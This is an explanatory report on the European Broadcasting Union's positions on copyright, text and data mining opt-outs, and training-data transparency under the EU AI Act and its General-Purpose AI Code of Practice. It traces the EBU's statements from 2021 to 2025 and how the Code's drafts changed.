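# The European Broadcasting Union on the EU's AI Code of Practice, copyright and training-data summaries

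## The EBU and the EU rules on copyright and AI training

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public service media in Europe and nearby countries. Its members, such as the BBC, ARD in Germany and France Télévisions, are broadcasters with a legal public remit. The EBU has taken positions on EU regulation of artificial intelligence since 2021. Two duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, are directly relevant to its members' programmes. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content they used for training. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the copyright duty, and the summary must follow a form from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Both documents were published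 in July 2025.

In practice the two duties depend on each other. EU law lets a broadcaster forbid AI developers from mining its programmes, but the broadcaster will struggle to tell whether a developer complied if it cannot find out what the developer copied.

### The EBU and its members

The EBU's *Our Members* page lists 70 Members, which represent 115 organisations in 57 countries. There are more organisations than Members because one Member can represent several broadcasters, as ARD does for Germany's regional stations. Membership is open to broadcasters from countries in the Council of Europe or the European Broadcasting Area, which the International Telecommunication Union defines. Eligibility therefore extends well beyond the EU, and the Members include broadcasters from the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Türkiye, Egypt and Algeria. The EBU suspended its Belarusian Member in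 2021 and its Russian Members in 2022.

The EBU says it also has 33 Associates on other continents, and that its Members run nearly 2,000 channels and services with a potential audience of more than one billion. Most people know it for the Eurovision Song Contest. It represents its Members before the EU institutions in Brussels and has a Legal & Policy Committee, for which Members nominate candidates.

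The EBU describes public service media as "both copyright holders and copyright users", and says they spend €20 billion a year on original European content. They own rights in the programmes they make, and they hold a separate related right in their broadcasts. They also use material whose rights belong to others. An evening bulletin might combine the broadcaster's own reporting with agency pictures and a few seconds of licensed music, and the broadcaster can only forbid copying of the parts whose rights it controls. So the EBU wants protection for creators, broad access to content, and room for rightsholders (those who own copyright or a related right) and users to negotiate terms.

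### The text and data mining exception

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital text, sound, images or data. Both mining and training a model usually involve copying. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a developer copies content into a dataset, formats it, and processes it during training and testing. Copyright does not protect bare facts, but copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies.

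The exception at issue is Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the 2019 Copyright Directive. The article works in three steps.

1. Anyone may make "reproductions and extractions" of works for mining, provided they have lawful access to them. Material that a rightsholder has put on the open web counts. The purpose can be commercial: Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* reads the provision as covering mining for all imaginable purposes.
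2. The miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.
3. None of this applies where the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". This reservation, in Article 4(3), is the opt-out.

Steps one and two cover copying for analysis. They do not permit publishing the result, so a chatbot that reproduces a news report raises a separate question. Nor do they provide for payment. Under recital 17 of the directive, member states should not provide compensation for mining under its exceptions. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves.) A broadcaster that does not opt out therefore receives no payment and cannot object to the copying. The European Commission's *Recital 105* page from the AI Act confirms that if a broadcaster validly opts out, the developer needs its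 authorisation. The broadcaster can then sell that authorisation.

A second exception in the same directive covers scientific research by universities and cultural heritage institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Under Recital 13, cultural heritage institutions include the archives of public broadcasters. A public broadcaster's archive could therefore mine other people's works for research while the broadcaster opts its own programmes out of mining by commercial developers.

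Whether a reservation is "appropriate" depends on where the work is. Under recital 18, a reservation for content on the public web must be made by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other works, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

The directive does not define "machine-readable", which causes much of the disagreement. On a narrow reading, the reservation must be a signal in a fixed format that a program can act on without interpreting it. On a broad reading, a plain sentence in the terms of use is enough, because software can read sentences too. Recital 18 supports the broad reading by naming terms and conditions. The narrow reading is more practical for crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages, because a crawler may pass through millions of sites, each with its own wording. Courts have not settled the question.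 A commentary on Mondaq contrasts rulings from Hamburg and Amsterdam, where one court treated the opt-out as a declaration to people and the other as a protocol for machines. Many rightsholders publish declarations anyway, and IFPI, the recording industry's international body, collects links to them on its *Reservations of Rights* page.

It is not settled whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI at all. Recital 105 of the AI Act assumes that mining techniques play a part in training, but the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say. The European Commission (2026) reported after the hearing in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case from Hungary, that the court must decide, among other things, whether training a language model is an act of reproduction and whether the exception covers it. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave an opinion later in 2026.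 Digital Policy Alert summarises it as finding that chatbots which reuse press publications in real time may infringe publishers' rights, and lists the case as still under deliberation. If the court held that Article 4 does not cover training, developers would need permission from the start, and broadcasters would not need to opt out.

### One clip, two websites

The most familiar machine-readable signal is robots.txt, a text file on a website that tells crawlers which pages not to visit. To keep out a crawler named ExampleBot, a broadcaster would write:

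```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler that follows the rules reads the broadcaster's robots.txt file first and doesn't copy the site if the file lists it as blocked. The file doesn't technically prevent access, so a crawler whose operator ignores it can still copy the site. The broadcaster also has to know a crawler's name to block it individually. It could block all crawlers at once, but that would include those of search engines.

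Suppose the broadcaster does all this properly, and also posts a two-minute clip from a documentary on a large video platform to reach younger viewers. The platform's engineers write the robots.txt file for that site. If they exclude ExampleBot, the clip has some protection for as long as that line stays in the file. If they allow ExampleBot, the crawler can copy the clip while obeying every robots.txt file it encounters.

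The text of Article 4(3) lends support to both sides on whether the broadcaster has reserved its rights in that clip. The broadcaster would argue that the article concerns the use of a *work*, so a clear reservation ought to apply wherever the work appears. The developer would answer that online reservations must be machine-readable, and that its crawler found no such signal at the address where it copied the clip.

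The other ways to reserve rights have gaps too. The platform's terms of service may prohibit scraping, but Article 4(3) calls for a reservation by the rightsholder, which the platform usually is not. The broadcaster could embed a reservation in the video file. The Code's copyright chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this "asset-based" metadata, as opposed to "location-based" metadata, which is tied to a web address. The embedded reservation stays with the clip only if the platform preserves it when converting the upload. A developer might also never crawl the platform, because it can take the clip from a dataset that someone else compiled.

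A writer for the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, attributes the mismatch to an assumption behind the law. From conversations with EU officials at the time, the writer understood the law to assume that professional content sits on websites that publishers own and control, and that people posting on social media were unlikely to care about reserving rights. This is one person's recollection, from an organisation with a stake in licensing, but it fits the wording of recital 18. The assumption does not account for a broadcaster's clip on a video platform.

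### The two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act left Article 4 unchanged and added obligations for providers, those who develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market. These obligations apply wherever the provider is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A broadcaster in Zurich or London can therefore read a provider's public summary just as one in Berlin can, but a copyright claim generally depends on the law of the country where the copying took place.

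The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out two obligations. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of Article 53's documentation duties, but they must meet both of these obligations.

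Recital 107 is the best guide to how much detail the summary needs, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) quotes it in full. Under the recital, the summary should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, "to exercise and enforce their rights under ...". It should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets. For example, it could list the main datasets and describe the other sources in a narrative.

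Those aims are in tension. To enforce its rights in a documentary, a broadcaster would like to know whether the developer copied it. A list of datasets might at best show that the developer had crawled the broadcaster's website. The AI Office will not investigate individual programmes either, because the Commission's notice, citing recital 108, rules out any "work-by-work assessment" of training data.

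### A voluntary Code and a mandatory template

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants, including rightsholders, contributed from July 2024, and the process included three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to show compliance.

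In its *General FAQ* (2025) on signing, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means, such as an analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information. In September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the copyright duty.

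The Code's copyright chapter states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A signatory can satisfy the AI Office about its copyright policy and still lose an infringement case brought by a broadcaster in a national court. Signatories may also withdraw at any time.

Unlike the Code, the template is the Commission's own work. The Commission issued it on 24 July 2025, after a consultation in summer 2024 that drew over 430 responses and a later round of comments from 111 stakeholders. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the Code. The two documents are easy to confuse because they came out two weeks apart as part of one package.

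### Dates of application and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effect, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), is a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change, as the National Law Review notes and the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page confirms.

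| Date | Effect on the copyright policy and the training summary |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Both duties start to apply to providers placing models on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce both, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The Commission adopted procedural rules for such cases on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement. It presents a complaint tool for AI *systems*, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, but mentions no channel specifically for rightsholders.

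The 2027 deadline matters to broadcasters because it covers every model released before August 2025. Providers of those models may also leave gaps in their summaries where information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps.

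## What the EBU asked for before the Code, 2021 to July 2024

The EBU set out a detailed position on AI training on 31 May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission had proposed the AI Act the month before, but the draft contained no rules on general-purpose models, so the EBU was writing about the 2019 Copyright Directive. It mainly wanted the EU to explain what the directive's text and data mining exception covered. By 2024 the EBU was talking mostly about transparency, and its statements on the AI Act no longer mentioned opt-outs.

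### The position paper of May 2021

The EBU wrote the paper in reply to a questionnaire. The questionnaire was part of a wider study for the Commission's copyright unit and covered both the material that goes into AI systems and the cultural works they produce (EBU, 2021).

The EBU (2021) wrote that mining seemed "limited to the production of information" that a computer can derive from works. That description covers software that counts how often each party's politicians appear in news bulletins, but may not cover software that learns from those bulletins how to write new ones. The EBU pointed out that the directive leaves this open, and asked the EU to clarify when and how the exception applies, whether it allows training on any lawfully accessible material regardless of purpose, and whether it covers training a system to produce creative content.

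The EBU wrote that training on protected material "may infringe" copyright, in particular the right of reproduction, the exclusive right to make copies. It did not claim that training was unlawful or ask the EU to narrow the exception. The paper opens with its members' own use of AI, which the EBU expected to "surge". A narrow exception would have protected the members' archives but restricted what their engineers could do with other people's works.

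The EBU was similarly cautious about moral rights, the personal rights of authors, such as the right to object to a distortion of their work. It accepted that authors might invoke these rights against AI training, but only as far as national law already allowed. It thought a stricter rule would probably "prevent innovation" where training led to no creative output. A broadcaster that trains a tool to tag its archive would benefit from that distinction.

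### Opt-outs, a register and licences

Article 4(3) requires rights to be reserved in an "appropriate" way, and the EBU asked which measures would qualify. It wrote that the method had to be practical and widely accessible for both rights holders and people who want to use the works. It suggested, for example, combining machine-readable technology with a licensing scheme, contracts or both. Someone mining the works would then find the refusal and a way to get permission in the same system. The EBU wanted this clarified for all text and data mining, whether or not it involved AI.

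The EBU was firmer in opposing a central register of opted-out works, at EU or national level. It reported "a consensus amongst EBU Members" that such a register would be difficult to implement. The register might also do harm, mainly through the administrative burden and the cost of running and updating it. The EBU gave no estimate of that cost, but the worry is understandable for broadcasters that produce new items every hour and own only some of the rights in many of them.

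A register could, however, attach the reservation to the work instead of to a web address, which would help when a broadcaster has posted a clip on someone else's video platform. The developer would still need a way to recognise the clip, such as matching it against a stored fingerprint, which would add to the cost. The EBU did not discuss this trade-off in 2021. It became more relevant in 2026, when the European Parliament proposed an opt-out list.

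The EBU was probably thinking about the register because of the questionnaire for the European Commission's *Study on copyright and new technologies* (2022), which presented 59 stakeholders with several scenarios for communicating opt-outs.

The EBU also objected to the idea of limiting rightsholders' opt-out to commercial uses, arguing that this would "broaden the initial scope" of the exception. Article 4 allows rightsholders to refuse non-commercial miners too, unless those miners can rely on the separate exception for scientific research. If the opt-out covered only commercial uses, a non-profit group outside the research exception could copy a broadcaster's programmes into a dataset even if the broadcaster had opted out.

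The EBU took a tentative position on payment in the paper. It wrote that one has to consider the value of creative content and how its makers earn money from it, especially when others use it for their own benefit. It did not ask for a licensing scheme, but if the study recommended one, the EBU wanted the Commission to clarify first which uses would need a licence and how the scheme would work.

On the remaining questions, the EBU preferred the status quo. It opposed copyright for output that AI generates without human intervention. It thought creating a new right for such output was premature, but did not rule out a short-term right to protect the investment. It also opposed making investment a general condition for related rights. A broadcaster's right arises from the act of broadcasting, and an investment test would have required EBU members to prove their investment as well.

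In the paper, the EBU asked about what the law permitted. It did not ask developers to disclose what they had trained on, or raise the problem of finding out what a developer had copied.

### The change after ChatGPT

For more than a year, the EBU treated the AI Act as separate from copyright. The EBU's *AI Act* (2022), a position from September of that year, is about the "high-risk" category and does not mention training data. The EBU feared that the category would cover tools its members used under editorial supervision, such as software that generates text or recognises faces in archive footage.

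In May 2023 the EBU called a members' meeting on AI and copyright. According to the notice, *AI & Copyright*, the aim was "a first discussion" of how public service media should position themselves on the use of protected material, including their own, to train systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The notice mentions that the EBU's intellectual property group had discussed the subject in May 2021, so the EBU evidently did not think its earlier paper had settled its view of generative AI. The EBU (2023) listed two presentations, one by its policy staff and one by a BBC intellectual property lawyer. The following month, a new task force issued a briefing for members, which the EBU (2023) described as mainly about newsrooms and audiences, with regulation as one topic among many.

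By then the European Parliament had proposed, in its June 2023 version of the AI Act, requiring providers of generative models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law" (quoted in Creative Commons' *European Parliament gives green light to AI Act*, 2023). The Parliament, the Council (which represents member states) and the Commission then had to agree on a common text in negotiations known as trilogues.

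The EBU published its priorities for those talks on 2 October 2023. Its *AI Act* (2023) described a dilemma for the media. If a broadcaster lets AI companies train on its content, chatbots may give citizens better answers, and people may still find the broadcaster if the chatbots name it as a source. But the chatbots may also take over its audience, which the EBU called "a huge risk of cannibalization".

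The EBU's main complaint was now about transparency. OpenAI had stopped saying which datasets it used, citing competition and safety, so media organisations could not tell whether their content was included. The EBU welcomed the Parliament's proposal as "a step in the right direction" and offered to help turn it into "an actionable and practical tool", but did not say how much detail that would require.

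In the priorities, the EBU mentioned opt-outs only to note that a number of public and private media organisations had blocked ChatGPT's crawler. It did not repeat its 2021 question about what counts as an appropriate reservation. It also did not ask for payment, though it noted that AI companies were building their business on media content and might cut the media off from revenue.

The EBU described the Parliament's proposal as mandating "the disclosure of information on copyright protected data". The proposal was for a summary, a word that already worried others in the sector. In VAUNET's *Position on the AI-Act-E and the ongoing trialogue* (2023), published two weeks later, Germany's private broadcasters also called the duty a step in the right direction, but quoted the summary wording and asked legislators to make it more specific. Organisations of authors and performers went further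 in the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They wanted "strong record-keeping" on protected works, and they wanted the Act not to mention the Article 4 opt-out because they doubted that it worked. The EBU is not a signatory.

### "Disclose the data"

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. In *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, the copyright researcher Paul Keller (2023) compared it with the Parliament's version. The summary now had to cover all training content, not just content protected by copyright, so providers were spared the unworkable task of separating the two. The deal also included an early version of recital 107, under which the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed. Keller approved of the result and called the duty a "relatively light requirement to publish high-level descriptions".

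On 31 January 2024, two days before member states voted on the deal, the EBU (2024) welcomed the final text of the AI Act as a milestone. On 13 March, the day of the Parliament's vote, the EBU (2024) called the Act a "first good attempt" and said some provisions still needed clarification, without naming them. The EBU (2024) welcomed the Act's publication on 12 July. In all three statements, it described the duty on training data and what broadcasters would gain from it.

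| Text | The duty | The benefit |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 31 January 2024 | "transparency obligations on training data" | "more transparency on how AI systems use their content" |
| EBU, 13 March 2024 | "to shed some light on the data used to train their models" | "more transparency on how AI systems use their content" |
| EBU, 12 July 2024 | "to disclose the data used to train their models" | "greater transparency on how AI systems use their content" |
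| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107 | "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" | helps copyright holders "to exercise and enforce their rights" |

The January wording is too general to be wrong, and the March wording is accurate, since a summary does reveal something about the training data. The July wording goes well beyond the Act, because disclosing data means letting others see it or at least listing what is in it. If a broadcaster had 40,000 news videos on its website, its staff could search for each of them in an index of the training data, but a summary might cover them all in one sentence about publicly available web pages.

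No change in the Act justified the stronger wording. The text of Article 53(1)(d) that the European Commission publishes has the same words on the summary as the December compromise that Keller quoted. The recital did change. In December the summary was to be "comprehensive in its scope". In the final version, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, it is only "generally comprehensive", but a new clause mentions helping copyright holders enforce their rights. That clause gives broadcasters an argument for more detail, though it does not require disclosure of the data.

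The July phrase comes from a quotation by Wouter Gekiere, the head of the EBU's Brussels office, in a short press release. The choice of verb looks more like loose drafting than a considered legal reading. The EBU had got it right in March, and the release's headline wrongly credits the European Parliament with publishing the Act, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Still, a broadcaster that relied on the release would have expected far more than the law guaranteed.

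As the benefit column shows, the EBU told its members all three times that they would learn more about how AI systems use *their* content. Almost any summary would achieve that if the developer had been publishing nothing. Whether a summary would also address the EBU's complaint of October 2023 depended on the AI Office's template, which did not exist yet.

Other rightsholders sounded less hopeful about the same text. The day after the EBU's January statement, a coalition of more than 200 creative and cultural organisations urged member states to approve the Act, but called its obligations "light-touch" and "a minimum basis". EANA (2024), the alliance of European news agencies, co-signed and published the coalition's statement. The coalition describes its members as including publishers, producers and photo agencies, but does not mention broadcasters.

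### Opt-outs and payment in 2024

None of the EBU's three statements mentions the Act's other copyright duty, to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. This is surprising, because the EBU had asked in 2021 how opt-outs should work, and Keller considered this duty "probably the more interesting and impactful of the two". The EBU had also asked in 2021 whether the exception covers AI training. Keller expected the reference to Article 4(3) to end that dispute, but it has since reached the Court of Justice.

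The duty had improved for broadcasters since the December compromise, which referred to "Union copyright law". The final article covers "copyright and related rights", and so expressly includes the right broadcasters hold in their broadcasts.

Commercial broadcasters were more specific at this stage. In March 2024 their association, ACT (2024), replied to a Commission consultation on competition in generative AI. It said that guidance from the AI Office on "the practical application of the opt-out" would be essential, along with effective guidelines on transparency. When the EBU (2024) announced its own reply to the consultation, it emphasised the risk that AI would strengthen the position of online platforms between the media and their audiences.

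The EBU said it wanted more than the Act provided. In *Do the Next Right Thing* (2024), its programme for that year's European elections, it listed the scraping of media content as a concern and wrote that "the AI Act was a start". On 11 June the EBU (2024) announced a strategic paper on generative AI with "some red lines". The announcement lists three areas for action: data use, the attribution and display of sources, and prominence and verification.

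It is harder to date the EBU's request for payment. Digital Watch's online profile *European Broadcasting Union* lists the same three areas and includes "due remuneration" under data use, along with control over whether and how AI companies train on media content. But the profile mentions events of 2025, so it cannot show that the EBU was already asking for payment in June 2024. None of the three statements on the Act shows this either.

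At the IBC broadcasting trade show in September 2024, EBU policy adviser François Lavoir said that broadcasters need to know who is using their content before they can opt out, and that the power to say yes or no gives them "the power to negotiate remuneration" (IBC, 2024). On this view, the other demands depend on transparency.

A weak point in the argument is that a provider owes the summary when it places a model on the market, by which time it has already copied the training material. A broadcaster that finds its website in the summary can block the crawler from then on and try to sell a licence for the next model. For the copies already made, the broadcaster has to show that it had validly opted out beforehand, or that the exception did not apply for some other reason.

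## The drafts of the Code and the EBU's part, September 2024 to June 2025

In September 2024 the Commission appointed a group of independent experts to draft the Code. They produced a first draft on 14 November, a second on 19 December and a third, the last open to comments, on 11 March 2025. Over those four months most of the copyright rules became less demanding. Rightsholders' organisations protested loudly, while the EBU focused publicly on a separate initiative addressed to AI companies.

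| Matter | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Follow robots.txt; best efforts for other machine-readable signals | The same, but efforts may depend on the company's size | Follow robots.txt; best efforts only for other protocols that are standardised or widely agreed |
| Publication | Publish crawler names and opt-out measures | The same, plus a summary of the copyright policy | Summary only "encouraged"; "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain crawler information |
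| Lawful access and pirate sites | Ensure lawful access; reasonable measures against crawling pirate sites | "Reasonable and proportionate" efforts on both | Do not bypass paywalls; reasonable efforts to exclude officially recognised pirate sites |
| Complaints | Contact point and complaints encouraged | Complaints about the use of specific works; small companies exempt | Complaints about breaches of the Code's copyright rules; no exemption |

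### Robots.txt and the other opt-outs

Peukert and Castets-Renard led the work on copyright, and all three drafts gave robots.txt more weight than any other opt-out. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to "employ web-crawlers that read and follow instructions expressed in accordance with" robots.txt, but only to make "best efforts" to identify and comply with other machine-readable signals.

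The robots.txt rule commits signatories to a result, so using a crawler that ignores the file breaks the Code, whereas "best efforts" only commits them to try. If a crawler overlooks a reservation embedded in a video file, for example, the signatory can answer that it tried to detect such reservations, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it tried hard enough. "Reasonable efforts", the third draft's phrase for pirate sites, usually requires even less, because a company can argue that a further step would have cost too much.

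Under copyright law, a valid opt-out applies no matter how hard the developer looked for it. The drafts could not change that, and the third expressly left copyright law unchanged. The softer wording did matter for supervision, because the AI Office would measure signatories against the Code.

The third draft also narrowed the range of signals covered by the best-efforts commitment. The European Commission's first draft had covered "appropriate machine-readable means" at the level of the source or the work. Under the third, a protocol had to come from a cross-industry standard-setting process, or be state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. COMMUNIA had pointed out a month earlier, in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), that the parties had not yet agreed on any standards for reserving rights, so the clause probably covered very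 little in March 2025.

For the documentary clip on a video platform, this meant that the outcome would still depend on the platform's robots.txt file in most cases. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, made much the same criticism from the start. In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), it also objected that the file is of limited use for music and audiovisual content, and that a website cannot use it to refuse AI training as such.

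The chairs replied that robots.txt was the only technical solution in wide use. After the third draft, they argued that the Code could only mandate compliance with opt-outs based on an international standard, according to COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). They had a practical point, since no company can promise to obey every signal anyone might invent. But the directive requires only that opt-outs be machine-readable, and COMMUNIA had suggested a workable alternative in which signatories would commit fully to every standard that emerged and the AI Office could keep an up-to-date list.

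A developer that took the clip from someone else's dataset would have had even less to do. Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would have had to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances from the supplier of a private dataset, check whether those assurances were plausible and, if they were insufficient, examine random samples. Under the third draft, they would only have had to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt, and checking the supplier's website could have been enough.

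A broadcaster might decide against opting out if it feared that doing so would remove its programmes from search results. In the first draft, signatories with a search engine "will take appropriate measures" to prevent such removal. The second and third drafts only encouraged them to do so.

### What developers would publish

The first draft required signatories to publish the names of all their crawlers and the measures they took to respect opt-outs, according to the law firm Bristows' *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Broadcasters need the names to block crawlers individually. The second draft kept both requirements and added a public summary of the signatory's copyright policy.

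The third draft reversed much of that. It "encouraged" signatories to publish the summary and required them to take "reasonable measures" to enable rightsholders to obtain information about crawlers, "for example" by making it public. A company could perhaps have met that requirement by answering enquiries. COMMUNIA blamed the AI companies' resistance for the changes and observed that a voluntary code can only contain commitments the companies are willing to sign.

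The companies also resisted disclosure in the training-data template, which the AI Office would write itself. The office's early outline required providers to list only the top 10% of the internet domains they had used, along with "main/large" datasets. COMMUNIA reports that rightsholders and civil society groups asked for complete lists, while providers opposed naming any domains. A 10% cut-off would probably have included the BBC's website but might have missed a small regional station's. The outline fell far short of the disclosure of "the data" that the EBU had described in July 2024.

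### Lawful access and pirate sites

In the first draft, signatories committed to "ensure" that they had lawful access to the works they mined, as the exception requires. The second draft reduced this to "reasonable and proportionate efforts". Rightsholders objected that this lowered their protection, while COMMUNIA thought it made the law stricter, because a developer would have to actively check its access instead of just avoiding illegal means.

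The third draft replaced the general commitment with two specific rules. Signatories would not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and they would make reasonable efforts to keep their crawlers away from pirate sites. The European news agencies' alliance EANA objected that readers might conclude that anything without a paywall was lawfully accessible to everyone for any purpose. That conclusion would matter to public broadcasters, which offer much of their output free of charge, because the ban on bypassing paywalls would do little to protect a news video that anyone can watch.

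The definition of a pirate site also changed. The first draft referred to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List, which COMMUNIA criticised because it records stakeholders' allegations rather than findings that a site has broken the law. The second draft replaced the list with a reference to "widely known" sites that infringe copyright on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses. The third added that a court or public authority in the EU or the European Economic Area must have recognised the site as meeting that description. Developers would know more precisely which sites to avoid, but a new site with pirated copies of a drama series would fall outside the rule until a court or public authority had recognised it.

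Both the pirate-site rule and the main opt-out rule in the third draft applied only to web crawling. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) gave the example of Meta, which had downloaded large datasets containing pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. BitTorrent is not web crawling, so a signatory could have done the same without breaking the pirate-site rule. The AI Act itself does not limit the copyright duty to crawling.

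### Complaints

Under the second draft, a rightsholder could complain to a signatory about the unauthorised use of specific works for training, but the third draft limited complaints to breaches of the Code's copyright commitments. A broadcaster that found its documentary in a dataset would have had to show that the developer had breached a commitment, such as the one to follow robots.txt, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

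The third draft was better in two ways. It no longer exempted small companies from accepting complaints, and it expressly allowed collective management organisations, which license rights for many owners, to complain on behalf of their members. But it set no deadline for a reply, as EANA noted, and it let signatories refuse to act on complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

### The EBU's part in the drafting

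The EBU appears to have published no comments on any of the three drafts, but it may have submitted some without publishing them. The AI Office promised participants that their responses to the first draft would remain confidential, in a feedback form that survives in COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). COMMUNIA chose to publish its own answers.

The EBU was following the policy debate. In February 2025 its Intellectual Property Group, which is open to members' legal and public affairs experts, heard two EBU policy staff, Vincent Sneed and Michele Evangelista, speak on the state of EU policy on copyright and AI. According to the programme on the EBU's *Intellectual Property Group* page, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben also spoke about a European marketplace for AI licensing and better metadata. The group can propose positions to the EBU's governing bodies, but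 only members can open the slides, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group proposed a position on the Code.

Neither the EBU nor ACT, the association of commercial broadcasters, signed the rightsholder coalitions' letter of January 2025, their statement of March 2025 or a later letter to national governments. Neither organisation has explained why. One plausible reason is that broadcasters use other people's works as well as owning their own, and that several signatories represent the composers, performers and producers that broadcasters negotiate with. It would be wrong to read the coalitions' demands as the EBU's.

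### The rightsholders' objections

The January letter went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The version that the magazine publishers' association EMMA posted lists 16 organisations, including newspaper publishers, film producers and record companies. They wrote that the second draft moved "further away" from the Act's objectives, and warned that developers might escape liability by relying on "flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers outside the EU. They also objected to the exemptions for small companies, which are equally bound by copyright law.

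EANA was more positive at that stage. Writing for its copyright committee in *Comments and suggestions on the second draft of the Code of Practice*, Krawarik, Majestr and colleagues (2025) appreciated that the drafters had already made several clarifications and improvements. But on 28 March EANA was among 38 organisations that rejected the third draft outright in IMPALA's *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), declaring that "no Code would be better" than this one.

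The coalition was wrong to say that the draft "removes entirely" the requirement to be transparent about compliance with opt-outs. The draft had weakened that requirement, but signatories still had to take reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain the information. The coalition had better grounds for calling the complaints procedure an "empty gesture", because the draft did not say what a signatory must do to resolve a complaint.

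An undated letter from much the same coalition, CEPIC's *EU AI Act*, was more conciliatory and proposed temporarily removing the copyright section from the Code so that the rest could go ahead. The signatories feared that developers would cite the Code in court as a guide to what copyright law requires. The Code could not bind a judge, but a company accused of infringement would have good reason to mention that it had followed a code drawn up with the Commission's support.

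ACT (2025) took a milder view, writing in a policy paper of 11 April that the Code might be "an appropriate first step" towards clarifying how developers should disclose their training data. It considered the existing opt-out tools unfit for purpose and wanted AI developers to build better ones. Like the EBU in 2021, it doubted that a central opt-out register was practical, citing potentially "sky-rocketing" costs and constant changes in ownership. It added that even a complete register would be useless unless AI companies disclosed what they used.

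ACT also raised the question of who may opt out when a programme contains the works of many rightsholders, which the drafts did not address. It proposed that whoever finally makes the content available should be able to opt out for everything in it. An evening bulletin with agency pictures and licensed music would then need only one reservation, from the broadcaster. This would suit public broadcasters equally well, although a composer who wanted to permit AI training might object.

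ACT insisted that licensing deals should be voluntary and direct. It rejected compulsory licensing for audiovisual works because rightsholders could lose control and receive too little for expensive productions.

### The case for looser rules

Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that several technology lobby groups also had concerns about the third draft. In *Planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025), the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel accepted the rules against pirated sources and against models that reproduce protected works, but objected to the rule on opt-outs.

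Bruegel estimated that 25–30% of online content was under an opt-out and that the share was rising. Developers would have to pay for that material or build worse models without it. They can negotiate with a few large publishers but not with millions of small rightsholders, and start-ups cannot afford licences. Bruegel concluded that the rules would harm competition and innovation in Europe. It saw no economic need for them, because using a work only for training does not harm its owner.

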